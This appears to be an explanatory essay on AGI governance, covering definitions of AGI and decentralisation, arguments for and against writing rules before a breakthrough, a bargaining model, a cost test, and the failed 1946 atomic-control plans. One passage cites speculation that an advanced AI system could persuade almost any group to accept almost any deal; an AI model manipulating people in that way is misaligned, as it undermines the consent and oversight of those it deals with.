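# Should decentralised governance be in place before an AGI breakthrough, and what would have to be settled first?

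## What do "decentralised governance" and "AGI breakthrough" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many of the largest AI organisations now treat it as a goal for the coming decade. One proposal for governing it is to set rules before the decisive advance comes and to share decisions among many parties, so that no single company or state controls it.

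Suppose a developer finishes training a new system, and over a few weeks of internal tests its staff find that it can do most of their research work. Nobody outside the company knows yet. Someone has to decide whether to set thousands of copies to work designing the next model, whether to sell access, whether to tell a government, whether to publish the system for anyone to use, and whether to switch it off until outsiders have examined it.

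For each of those choices, somebody holds a decision right, which is the recognised authority to make that choice about an AI system. By default the developer holds most of these rights, within the law, because it owns the system and owns or rents the machines. But the holder of a right may not be the one able to act on it. An engineer with the password may be able to copy the system without the authority to do so, and an international council might have the authority to halt the system but no means of doing it.

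### AGI, breakthrough and takeoff

Definitions of AGI differ in what they require. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets the bar at roughly the median person on most cognitive tasks. Other definitions require machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a system could pass the first test years before the second. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) grouped the better-known definitions by what they count as an achievement, such as performance on tasks, replacement of paid labour or efficiency in learning new skills. He found that a system that outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks would count as AGI only under the performance definitions. He did the sorting and scoring alone, so the exact verdicts deserve some caution. A treaty clause that began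 "once AGI exists" would still take effect at different times for signatories who used different definitions.

An AGI breakthrough is an advance in capability large enough to shift power sharply towards whoever controls the system. Because this definition concerns relative power, it doesn't coincide with reaching AGI. A system that found software flaws much faster than anyone could fix them might shift power sharply while remaining poor at most other intellectual work. Conversely, if five rivals reached AGI in the same month, the balance of power among them might barely move, even if it moved between them and everyone else. Genewein and colleagues doubt the picture of a single transformative step and think a series of large changes across many fields of science and technology may be more apt. If so, "before the breakthrough" doesn't refer to a single date.

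Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to systems far beyond it, and people disagree deeply about how fast it would be. The argument for a fast takeoff is that AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems, which speed up research again. The speed of this feedback loop depends on how much faster capability grows as capability increases. If capability *x* grows at the rate *kx*, where *k* is a constant, growth is exponential and each doubling takes the same time. If it grows at the rate *kx*², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Real systems run into limits long before that, and the curve flattens into an S. Genewein and colleagues concede that nobody knows where the flattening starts for automated AI research.

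Their own estimate of the inputs doesn't settle the question either. Each year, the computation available per dollar of hardware grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these increase effective computing power a little over tenfold a year. But if each further step in capability needs exponentially more computing power, tenfold yearly growth produces only steady, linear progress.

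So informed people can look at the same trends and reach very different forecasts. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher who leads the AGI Society and the decentralised AI project SingularityNET, told Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that he expects AGI in 2029 and superintelligence within months of it. Some scholars, by contrast, expect AGI to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt.

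In late 2026, the strongest systems already do some work that specialists would count as research. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent feats includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from one batch of runs (many in a form that a computer can check), the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. Their source for the mathematics and the Linux flaws is largely OpenAI itself. ARC-AGI-3, an outside test, puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's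 reasoning from one request to the next. Senior figures at NVIDIA and OpenAI have said that AGI is here, without naming a definition. Whether or not the term fits, the developer in the opening case is no longer a very distant hypothetical.

### Three things called decentralisation

The term "decentralised" is also ambiguous. In *Defining Decentralization*, Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) found no definition that holds across computing. One of their examples is federated learning, an AI technique in which many phones or hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a central server, which combines them. Engineers often call this decentralised because the data stays with the participants, yet every participant depends on that one server. Szeląg and colleagues therefore want anyone who uses the word to state which aspect of the system is decentralised,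 such as ownership or authority.

In discussions of AI, "decentralised" covers at least three things: spreading hardware over many machines and places, spreading authority over many decision-makers, and making the model itself freely available. Three dimensions proposed in 2017 by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, help to keep these apart. (A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain jointly without a central bookkeeper.) *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (Axelsen, Jensen and Ross, 2022) summarises them. The architectural dimension is how many computers make up the system. The political dimension is how many people or organisations control those computers. The logical dimension is whether the system's interface and data form a single whole. Buterin's rough test for the logical dimension, reported in *Triple-entry Accounting, Blockchain and Next of Kin*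 (2021), is whether both halves would carry on as independent units if the system, including its users, were cut in half.

Hardware and authority correspond to Buterin's first two dimensions. Free availability comes closest to the logical one, though he was writing about blockchains and the fit is loose. A blockchain keeps one agreed record, so if it were split in two, the halves would soon hold conflicting versions. A freely available AI model passes the test easily, because each half of its users would still have the whole model.

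Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the file. Every copy is as good as the original, and its new owner can retrain it, remove its safeguards or combine it with other software. A copy that someone runs and changes independently of the original is called a fork.

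Suppose one company trains a powerful model and publishes the weights. This spreads the right to run and alter the model, but the company's board alone chose what to train, what data to use and when to release it. Publication also eliminates one decision right, because afterwards nobody, including the publisher, can halt every copy. People who hope open release will spread control over AGI therefore need to specify which kinds of control they mean.

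The opposite arrangement is easy to imagine too. Twenty states build a single data centre, and their treaty requires fifteen votes before anyone may start a large training run. Authority is spread while the hardware could hardly be more concentrated, and the weights might never leave the building. (The state on whose soil the building stands would have some physical advantages that the treaty can't vote away.)

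The remaining combination is a network of many machines under one controller, and blockchain organisations are the clearest example. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body whose members vote through software on a blockchain. The software consists of smart contracts, programs that run automatically once set conditions are met. Separate contracts may hold the treasury, count votes and issue tokens, which are digital units that members can usually buy and sell. Members vote by connecting the digital wallet that holds their tokens and signing a message to approve or reject a proposal. A successful vote changes the code directly in some DAOs, while in others people have to carry out the result. Members who don't want to follow every proposal can lend their voting power to a delegate and keep their tokens.

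Most such bodies use token-weighted voting, in which influence is proportional to tokens held. An investor who owns 51% of the tokens wins every simple-majority vote, no matter how many machines run the network or where they are. If the two largest holders own 40% and 15%, they can win every such vote by voting together. Researchers call the smallest number of parties who could together take control of a blockchain its Nakamoto coefficient, which is one in the first example and two in the second.

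This kind of concentration can also arise without anyone planning it. *Decentralisation in the blockchain space* (Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman, 2021) describes how Bitcoin pays a randomly chosen machine for confirming each batch of transactions. An individual operator's chance of payment is so small that operators formed pools, and a handful of pools came to control most of the confirming power, even though the network's machines remain scattered around the world. The main alternative gives more confirming power to those who put up more money, which the article notes replaces the power of pools with that of capital. The number of participants can also be a misleading measure of decentralisation, since one actor may pose as thousands.

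*The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, a16z's reply to Buterin, reserves "decentralised" for the structure of power, because engineers already have terms such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for the other senses. a16z is a venture capital firm with a commercial interest in the subject, since it invests in blockchain projects, but it seems right on this point. The international standard for blockchain vocabulary, quoted in *Decentralization* (2025), also makes distributed control the defining feature. Decentralised governance is therefore an arrangement in which no person, company or state can make the main decisions alone. Hardware and open weights still matter because they can make such an arrangement easier or harder to maintain.

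That definition is easy to meet. Two companies that had to agree on everything would meet it, and they might readily agree to keep everyone else out. Axelsen and colleagues set stricter criteria for DAOs. The design must resist collusion and stay stable over the long run, and its decision procedures must be open and visible to all. A body governing AGI would probably need to meet similar criteria, because a breakthrough would make collusion among its members unusually profitable.

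### Many centres instead of one

A DAO is still one organisation, with many voters inside it. Authority can also be spread over many organisations. In polycentric governance, several independent authorities with overlapping powers check and adjust to one another. The best-known account of how this works comes from Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren brought the idea into the study of cities in 1961, when reformers wanted to merge the many small public agencies in American metropolitan areas because they thought the arrangement was chaotic. The three argued that formally independent bodies may compete, sign contracts with one another and take disputes to a common forum, and so may behave as a coherent system. Whether they do so in a given place has to be established by studying that place.

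In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments in Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and elsewhere, and found no case in which a large central department did better across several measures than smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods. But the same metropolitan areas worked more efficiently when only a few producers supplied shared services such as radio communication and crime laboratories. Later work on 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries found that regular monitoring by the group itself mattered more to the state of the forest than the group's social ties, its dependence on the forest or its formal organisation.

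Ostrom also applied the approach to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and firms should act without waiting for a global treaty. She acknowledged that emissions may move to places with looser rules, that some parties benefit from others' restraint, and that the people who certify reductions may be overworked or unqualified. All of these problems have counterparts in AI, where a developer can move a training run abroad. One city's emissions cuts still help if its neighbour makes none, but restraint over AGI may not add up in the same way. If nineteen developers hold back and the twentieth makes the breakthrough, the nineteen may have changed little except who made it. Ostrom's findings give reason to doubt that many centres of authority must mean disorder, but they come from settings where one member's defection was rarely decisive, which may not be true of AGI.

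### Two claims

The proposal combines a claim about timing with a claim about who decides. The first claim is that rules for training, releasing and halting a system must be in place before an AGI breakthrough. "In place" could mean a signed text or a working body with staff and access to the machines, which takes far longer to build. The second claim is that no single party should be able to make these training, release and halting decisions alone, regardless of when the rules take effect.

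Some people hold one of these claims without the other. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants guardrails now. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, he would start with a single industry-funded American standards body, voluntary at first and mandatory later, with other countries following. His position is close to the timing claim, but with one state in the lead. Goertzel argues for decentralised acceleration, which emphasises spreading AGI widely and gives no obvious reason to delay it until the rules are ready. *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026) reports a warning from the futurist Jerome Glenn that the window for global governance is closing fast. If he is right, that is a reason to hurry, but it leaves open whether to create one strong authority or many.

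The two claims also depend on different evidence. A fast takeoff would strengthen the case for early rules but might weaken the case for spreading authority, since bodies with many members tend to decide slowly. A string of badly run DAOs would be evidence against one way of sharing power, but wouldn't help decide whether to write the rules this year or wait.

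## Why should the rules come first, and what is the case for waiting?

The case for writing rules before a breakthrough rests on four claims. Institutions take years to build, a breakthrough may leave only months to act, whoever achieves it will then have little reason to share control, and the parties can agree more easily now, while nobody knows who will win. Different people have argued for different claims, on different evidence, and a reader can accept some and reject the rest.

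### Years to build, months to act

Futurist Jerome Glenn heads the Millennium Project, which studies global futures. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, he estimated in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* that creating and ratifying a treaty on AGI and setting up a system to enforce it may take ten, twenty or more years. Some experts thought AGI itself was possible within ten to twenty years, so he concluded that work on the treaty should begin as soon as possible. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) also warns that unless an international system of rules and continuous audits exists before AGI arrives, a superintelligence could emerge that people would not have chosen.

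Three years later, Glenn (2026) still wants national licensing systems and a UN agency in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet. But he now cites a 2025 estimate from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AGI could be three to five years away, which would mean 2028–2030. If governments began a treaty in 2026 and took ten years, they would not finish until 2036. Glenn says political leaders must move faster than they ever have. They may be able to, but then the ten-to-twenty-year estimate no longer applies to what he is asking for. A long building time is a reason to start early only if it is fairly close to the time available. If an institution would take far longer to build than the time left, the conclusion should be to build a smaller one.

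In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume superintelligence and examine what would follow for policy. They note that well-considered norms and institutions typically take years or decades to develop. If change is very fast, governments might rush through bad regulation, or good regulation might not keep up. They expect the problem to be worse between countries, where institutions are weaker and cultures have less in common.

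Others give much shorter deadlines. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a post of May 2026, Goertzel thinks human-level AGI could emerge within 12 to 18 months, which would mean between May and November 2027. He adds that it could easily take 36 to 48 months instead, and the 2029 date he gave Shapira falls in that slower range. The 12 to 18 months are the time in which OpenBGI, which he is founding, could establish itself as the open foundation on which others build AGI, not a deadline for governments. He has an obvious interest in the window being real and short, because he wrote the post to recruit managers, researchers and investors for OpenBGI, and SingularityNET, which he also founded, would help distribute OpenBGI's systems.

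His forecast also depends on the view, which many people dispute, that enlarging language models no longer brings worthwhile gains and that designs like his own will replace them. He claims that ten times more training computation now gives only about twice the improvement on benchmarks, but he cites no source.

Emad Mostaque, who founded the AI company Stability AI, spoke around 2024 of a window of a year or two. That time has more or less passed, and nobody can point to an event that closed the window. This is a reason to be wary of the next precise deadline, though the window may have been real, since an opportunity can fade gradually. In views gathered by the Millennium Project in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared forecasting AI to looking into fog, with a wall about five years out. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected that finding the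 missing ideas would take at least a decade, and that making them work at the scale of AGI would perhaps take another.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists and the best-known proponents of the "normal technology" view, reject the premise that a breakthrough would leave only months to respond. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates progress in AI methods from the building of products, and both from the slower process by which organisations learn to use them. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. Factories gained much from it only once their owners rearranged buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. If AI follows the same course, there would still be decades to respond to the economic effects of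 a sudden advance in a laboratory.

However, someone who misuses AI can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The same seems true of a developer that used a breakthrough to break into rivals' computers or speed up its own research. Slow adoption is therefore a good answer to fears of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker answer to the timing argument, which is about a sudden shift of power.

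### Would the winner share?

Goertzel's main reason for acting early is a claim about capture. If a single faction can seize AGI infrastructure, he argues, then it very probably will. His chief example is OpenAI, which began with promises of openness and then adopted a "capped profit" structure. In his telling, the nonprofit above the company had neither money nor teeth, and commercial pressure took over once the software worked. He thinks the same has happened less dramatically at every other major laboratory, and that no promise by founders survives enough pressure from capital. (He includes himself among the people nobody should trust with the first AGI.)

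This is a single case described by a competitor, plus a broad assertion about the others. It also concerns how money affects a company on the way to AGI, while the timing argument depends on what a winner would do afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues describe a more direct mechanism. In some scenarios, the first superintelligent system, or whoever controls it, gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could determine the whole future. Automated security and surveillance could also let a regime keep power without support from the public or even much of the elite. They present these as possibilities that deserve attention and don't claim that either is likely.

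Their paper also contains an opposing argument, that sharing becomes cheaper as the winner becomes richer. They calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would give every person alive $40,000 a year. A winner that cared even slightly about other people could then make them all comfortable at a trivial cost to itself. Bostrom and colleagues think that, with such abundance, whether the winner is generous at all matters more than how generous it is.

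That is much less reassuring about control than about money. Paying everyone an income leaves the payer nearly as wealthy as before, but giving fifteen states a vote on whether to halt a system takes away the payer's power to decide alone. A winner could be very generous with money and still keep every decision right that matters. The timing argument is therefore stronger for rules about training, releasing and halting systems than for rules about distributing the proceeds.

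The winner's lead might also be too short for any of this. Kapoor and Narayanan think that well-resourced adversaries can match the most capable systems within months, and that open-weight models lag only a few months behind the best closed ones. A company that expects its rivals to catch up that quickly has ordinary reasons to negotiate with them. This is less reassuring if takeoff is fast, because a lead of a few months might grow while rivals are still copying the previous model.

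Bostrom and colleagues speculate that a sufficiently advanced system might be able to persuade almost any person or group to accept almost any deal. Agreement reached after that point would be poor evidence that the terms were fair, and they suggest that consent might then count only if the weaker side had a qualified AI adviser of its own. Parties who bargain before such a system exists avoid this problem.

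### Bargaining before anyone has won

The political philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they would occupy in it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people are now in a similar position with advanced AI, because nobody is sure when or where it will arrive, or who will build it. Each further unit of wealth is usually worth less to its owner than the one before, so most parties should prefer a guaranteed share of the gains to a small chance of everything, much as people buy insurance. Bostrom and colleagues think power works similarly for most people, who would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives.

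A small example, with illustrative numbers that are not theirs, shows the strength and limits of this reasoning. Suppose three developers have equal chances of winning a prize worth 99, and each values a sum of money at its square root. A developer then needs four times the money to be twice as well off, which is one simple way to represent diminishing returns.

If they agree to share, each receives 33, and the square root of 33 is 5.74. If they race, each has a one-in-three chance of receiving 99, whose square root is 9.95, and otherwise gets nothing. The gamble is worth 9.95 ÷ 3, or 3.32. All three therefore prefer to share, even though the total prize is the same.

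Now suppose one developer believes it is ahead and puts its chance of winning at *p*. The gamble is worth *p* × 9.95 to that developer, which exceeds 5.74 once *p* is above about 58%. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the prize. With *n* developers and an equal split, it is 1 divided by the square root of *n*, so a developer would refuse the agreement above 71% if there were two developers and above 32% if there were ten. A frontrunner needs less confidence to refuse a larger agreement because its equal share is smaller.

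A deal is still possible when one developer is ahead, because the shares can be unequal. A developer with a 60% chance of winning would accept anything worth at least 0.6 × 9.95, or 5.97, which corresponds to 35.6 units of the prize. The other two, with a 20% chance each, could concede that much and keep 31.7 units apiece, which is far better for them than racing. But inconsistent beliefs can prevent a deal. If all three developers put their own chance at 60%, they would demand 35.6 units each, or 107 in total, so no split of the 99 available would satisfy them, even though at least two of them must be badly mistaken about their chances.

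Glenn describes another belief with a similar effect. Each company thinks it is more responsible than its rivals and so feels a duty to reach AGI first. They all then race, and perhaps cut corners, for reasons they see as public-spirited. In the terms of the example, each company puts a lower value on a world in which it agreed to share, because it doesn't trust what the others would do with their part.

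The result also depends heavily on the square root. If the developers valued money in simple proportion to its amount, the threshold would fall to one in three, and any developer that thought itself even slightly ahead would refuse an equal split. Bostrom and colleagues make their claim about typical individuals and most actors. The people who would have to sign run leading AI companies or great powers, and they may not be typical in their appetite for control.

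Once the race is over, the developers know who won. The winner gets 9.95 by keeping the prize and 5.74 by honouring the agreement, so it always prefers to break the deal that it was right to sign. The two losers want to enforce the deal but may no longer be able to. Even an unreliable deal would be worth signing if it required no sacrifice. One that held three times in ten would be worth 0.3 × 5.74 + 0.7 × 3.32, or about 4.05, to each developer, compared with 3.32 for no deal. In practice, a serious agreement requires some restraint from its members before the breakthrough, and a developer that slows down while the others quietly carry on lowers its own chance of winning.

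Most of the world isn't among the three developers and has no chance of winning. These people would very much like an agreement but have little to offer in return. Bostrom and colleagues use the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but bears her share of any risk of catastrophe. They argue that fairness requires giving her some of the benefit if things go well. The bargain gives the developers no selfish reason to include her, and the three companies could cooperate by dividing the benefits only among themselves.

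### The case for waiting

The classic difficulty with early rules is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course fairly easily, but they can't yet tell what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, other technologies, investments and habits depend on it, so changing it means changing many other things too.

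Supporters of early rules for AGI tend to focus on the second half, the loss of control, but the first half applies equally to them. Someone who wrote rules for AGI in 2015 might have focused mostly on game-playing agents and said little about language models. A limit on the computation used to train a model may work well until developers find ways to gain as much by letting the finished model compute for longer. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) makes the same criticism of regulation tied to training scale alone, since recent gains have come partly from what developers do after the main training run.

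The severity of the dilemma depends on the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in a UCLA law journal, separates what people know about a risk from how far they can control it. It lists three kinds of issue that have been particularly hard to manage: newly identified causes of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and poorly defined. AGI is poorly defined and seems to belong to all three categories.

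Xavier reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* restates the dilemma for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench weak or badly aimed measures if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. Xavier adds that scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, range from a plateau in AI progress by 2030 to continued acceleration, and that the OECD doesn't think current evidence rules out any of them.

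Narayanan and Kapoor are particularly worried about premature lock-in. They argue that regulation creates categories and so may freeze products, business models and forms of organisation before anyone knows which ones are good. If a law labels all AI in hiring or insurance as high-risk, it treats a program that reads scanned forms like one that rejects applicants. In the follow-up they recall American attempts to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would shield criminals. The government imposed export controls, proposed mandatory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to secure online banking and shopping. Misconceived rules can therefore be reversed, but reversing them can take years of litigation and politics.

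Another worry is that the leading companies would write the rules, because they know the most about the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that licences for building powerful models, or bans on open weights, would reduce competition and concentrate the market. Goertzel's claim about capture weakens his own argument here, since creating a rule-making body before the breakthrough would give factions one more thing to capture.

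Waiting doesn't obviously reduce incumbents' influence over the rules, however. Today's leading developers have rivals of similar strength, so governments can still learn about one by questioning another. After a breakthrough, the regulator might have to rely on the one company that understands the system. Incumbents' influence is a strong reason to care about who drafts the rules and whether outsiders can check their work, but a weaker reason to delay drafting them, unless the incumbents' lead might shrink in the meantime.

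Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict in detail. They favour policies that would help whichever way AI develops, such as early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and better defences for vulnerable computer systems. They also want governments to make gathering evidence a policy goal in its own right, and to be ready to change course if AI takes a different path. This is adaptive regulation, in which governments base rules on evidence and revise them as the evidence changes.

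In arguing for waiting, they oppose restrictions based on harms that nobody has yet observed, but they don't argue for doing nothing. They object most when the burden falls on companies that build a tool rather than on the people who misuse it, or when governments bypass the normal legislative process. They accept that precaution is sometimes right but want a stronger justification for it. Any limit on AGI that takes effect before AGI exists is precautionary by definition, so it has to meet their higher standard.

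Yet they also warn in their 2026 essay that if policymakers don't invest in resilience through ordinary legislation now, events may force them into more onerous and less effective measures. An unprepared government that learns of a breakthrough will probably issue an emergency order, the kind of rule they like least. Ordinary democratic procedure is slow, so a concern for it is some reason to begin early.

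Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said in the Millennium Project's 2023 collection that developers should learn by releasing weaker systems first and adapting as they go, so that society never has only one chance to get it right. He added that OpenAI would change its plans if the dangers of continued release outweighed the benefits. Gradual release produces evidence that no committee could have foreseen. But it also leaves the company to decide both what to release and when the dangers outweigh the benefits, and advance rules are meant to replace that arrangement.

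### Provisional rules

The usual reply to Collingridge is to make early decisions that are easy to correct, as he himself recommended. He thought that people choosing a course for a new technology were acting in ignorance, without even reliable odds, and should therefore prefer decisions they could easily reverse. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling review his work for its bearing on accountability in innovation and list incrementalism, or proceeding by small steps, among its themes.

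For AGI this would mean adopting rules now on the understanding that they are provisional. Xavier proposes a fairly concrete version for public bodies that use AI. Officials agree in advance on triggers, such as a particular capability or a pattern of incidents, that automatically lead to stricter access, independent review or suspension. A review every three or six months covers incidents, near misses and changes in how much the systems do on their own. He wants the arrangement to remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. He synthesised the framework from other people's reports and acknowledges that he hasn't tested it.

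However, a rule that is easy to correct is usually also easy to abandon. An expiry date keeps an obsolete limit on training runs from staying in force, and also gives the winner of the race a date after which it can ignore the limit. Goertzel draws the opposite conclusion to Collingridge and wants the foundation at the head of OpenBGI to hold its mission irrevocably, so that no later board or buyer can redirect it. That is a valuable safeguard if his idea of beneficial AGI is right, but it would also protect any unnoticed mistake in that idea.

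A sensible compromise would make an agreement's technical thresholds, lists of dangerous capabilities and testing methods easy to change, because they will go out of date quickly. It would make it much harder to change the membership of the body that revises them, the majority that body needs and the right of inspectors to enter a data centre, since these are what a winner would most want to weaken. Bostrom and colleagues ask for something similar when they list both continuity and adaptability among the qualities of good governance. They don't say how to combine the two, and this may be the hardest part of the proposal to draft. After a breakthrough, people will need to change some basic rules within weeks, and a winner that wants to escape control will claim that its own proposals are equally necessary.

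### When is it worth acting early?

A simple test combines these considerations. Let *L* be the loss if a breakthrough occurs and no effective rules constrain it. Let *q* be the chance that, if we wait, the breakthrough comes before any rules. Let *h* be the chance that existing rules still hold after the breakthrough. Let *m* be the loss from rules that fit badly because people wrote them too soon, including lost benefits and misdirected effort.

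Under early rules, the world pays *m* for certain and suffers the loss only if the rules fail to hold. The expected cost is *m* + (1 − *h*) × *L*. If the world waits, rules exist in time with probability 1 − *q* and hold with probability *h*, so it has effective protection with probability (1 − *q*) × *h*. The expected cost of waiting is [1 − (1 − *q*) × *h*] × *L*. Early rules are better when their expected cost is lower, and after cancelling the common terms this becomes

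*m* < *q* × *h* × *L*.

The values *L* = 100, *q* = 0.4 and *h* = 0.3 are assumed for illustration. Early rules then leave an expected loss of 70, because they fail 70% of the time. Waiting leaves an expected loss of 82, because effective rules exist in only 18% of cases (0.6 × 0.3). The difference is 12, so early rules are worth having if their misfit causes a loss of less than 12.

The three factors multiply, so a low value for any one of them can defeat the argument. Someone who is certain of a fast takeoff but thinks no winner would obey a treaty has a high *q* and an *h* near zero, and should see little point in early rules. With *h* at 0.05, the tolerable misfit cost in the example falls from 12 to 2. Advocates of urgency usually focus on *q*, the danger of being too late, but *h* deserves at least as much attention. The best guide to *h* is how advance agreements on other technologies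 have fared.

The formula also assumes that rules written later would hold no better than rules written early. This may favour early rules too much, because later ones would fit the technology better and people might respect them more. If later rules held half the time and early ones 30% of the time, waiting would give effective protection in 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of cases. Early rules would do the same, so any harm from their poorer fit would make waiting the better choice. But rules agreed now, behind a veil of ignorance about who will lead, may attract broader consent, which could make them hold better than rules that a frontrunner negotiates once it knows it is ahead.

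Provisional rules lower the misfit cost, *m*, but may also lower *h*, the chance that the agreement holds against the winner. They help only if *h* doesn't fall too far. Suppose a rigid agreement has an *m* of 15, which fails the test because it is above the threshold of 12, and adding reviews and an expiry date cuts *m* to 6. If the same clauses reduce *h* from 0.3 to 0.2, the threshold drops to 8 and the provisional version passes. If they reduce *h* to 0.1, the threshold drops to 4 and the provisional version fails too.

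Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing policy on estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game, but for AI catastrophe there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. The estimates are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are uncertain too, and a restriction might even make a catastrophe more likely. Collingridge's point about deciding in ignorance supports the same objection.

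They are right that nobody should put numbers like these into a law. If reasonable estimates of *q* run from 0.04 to 0.4, the threshold in the example runs from 1.2 to 12, a range wide enough to justify almost any policy. The test is still useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two people may both call for delay, one because she expects decades of gradual change (a low *q*) and the other because he thinks treaties are worthless against a winner (a low *h*). Evidence of faster progress should change her mind but not his. A measure with a very small *m*, such as compulsory incident reports, can pass the test across most of the plausible range, which is roughly why Narayanan and Kapoor already support it.

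### Early rules of what kind?

The test does not depend on how many parties make the decisions. The variable *h* would be just as high if a single trusted agency enforced the rules as if thirty independent bodies did, provided the agency was equally hard to defy. Most of the argument behind the test does not depend on the number of parties either. Slow institutions and a short window are reasons to start building governance now, but that governance could be Hassabis's American standards body.

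The fear of a winner who refuses to share comes closest to supporting decentralisation, since it is a fear of concentrated control. But states could guard against such a winner either by spreading authority over many bodies or by placing every advanced system under one international agency and watching that agency closely. Bostrom and colleagues leave the choice open, asking for a capable governing agency that may be "individual or collective, centralized or distributed". They also allow that preventing a catastrophe might require some actor to be able to establish a single world authority.

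The bargaining example is also neutral between centralised and decentralised governance. The developers agree to divide a prize, but a single trustee could hold the money and pay out the shares. They would need a separate reason to divide the decisions as well, for instance that none of them trusts any trustee. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are among the most prominent critics of early restrictions, think resilience requires polycentric governance.

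## Have rules written before a technology arrived held afterwards?

The chance that rules made early still hold after the breakthrough, *h*, is the hardest term to estimate in the test *m* < *q* × *h* × *L*. Nobody can measure it for AGI, but governments and companies have tried to settle who would control a technology before it matured. Three of the cases below concern atomic energy, deep-sea mining and communications satellites, and two are private commitments about AI.

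Five chosen cases can't give a success rate. One of them never took effect, and a different selection would give a different result. For example, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and no state is known to have broken that ban. The five cases are more useful for showing how such rules fail and who dismantles them.

### Atomic energy: who disarms first?

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, the best-known plan for controlling atomic energy, came slightly too late to count as a rule written in advance. Advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, published it in March 1946, after the United States had used two atomic bombs but before any other country had a bomb or any nuclear power station existed.

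The advisers thought inspection alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, so inspectors visiting nationally owned plants would have to judge their owners' intentions. The report proposed an international authority that would control the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Inspectors would then have a much simpler job, because any such plant not run by the authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would face others with similar plants on theirs.

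Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, took a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China can each block action by the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes in a body where the United States had more allies, so giving up the veto would have exposed it to punishment by a majority it didn't trust. Baruch replied that if a treaty's strongest members could veto their own punishment, it would bind only the weaker ones.

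Inspection was another obstacle. Soviet negotiators objected to foreign officials moving through their country and to foreign ownership of their industry. In 1947 they offered to allow periodic inspection of declared plants, but did not say how anyone would find undeclared ones.

The two sides also disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge to build more. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed on 19 June that states first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. The Americans would then have given up their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was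 building its own. Neither side could compensate the other for taking the first risk.

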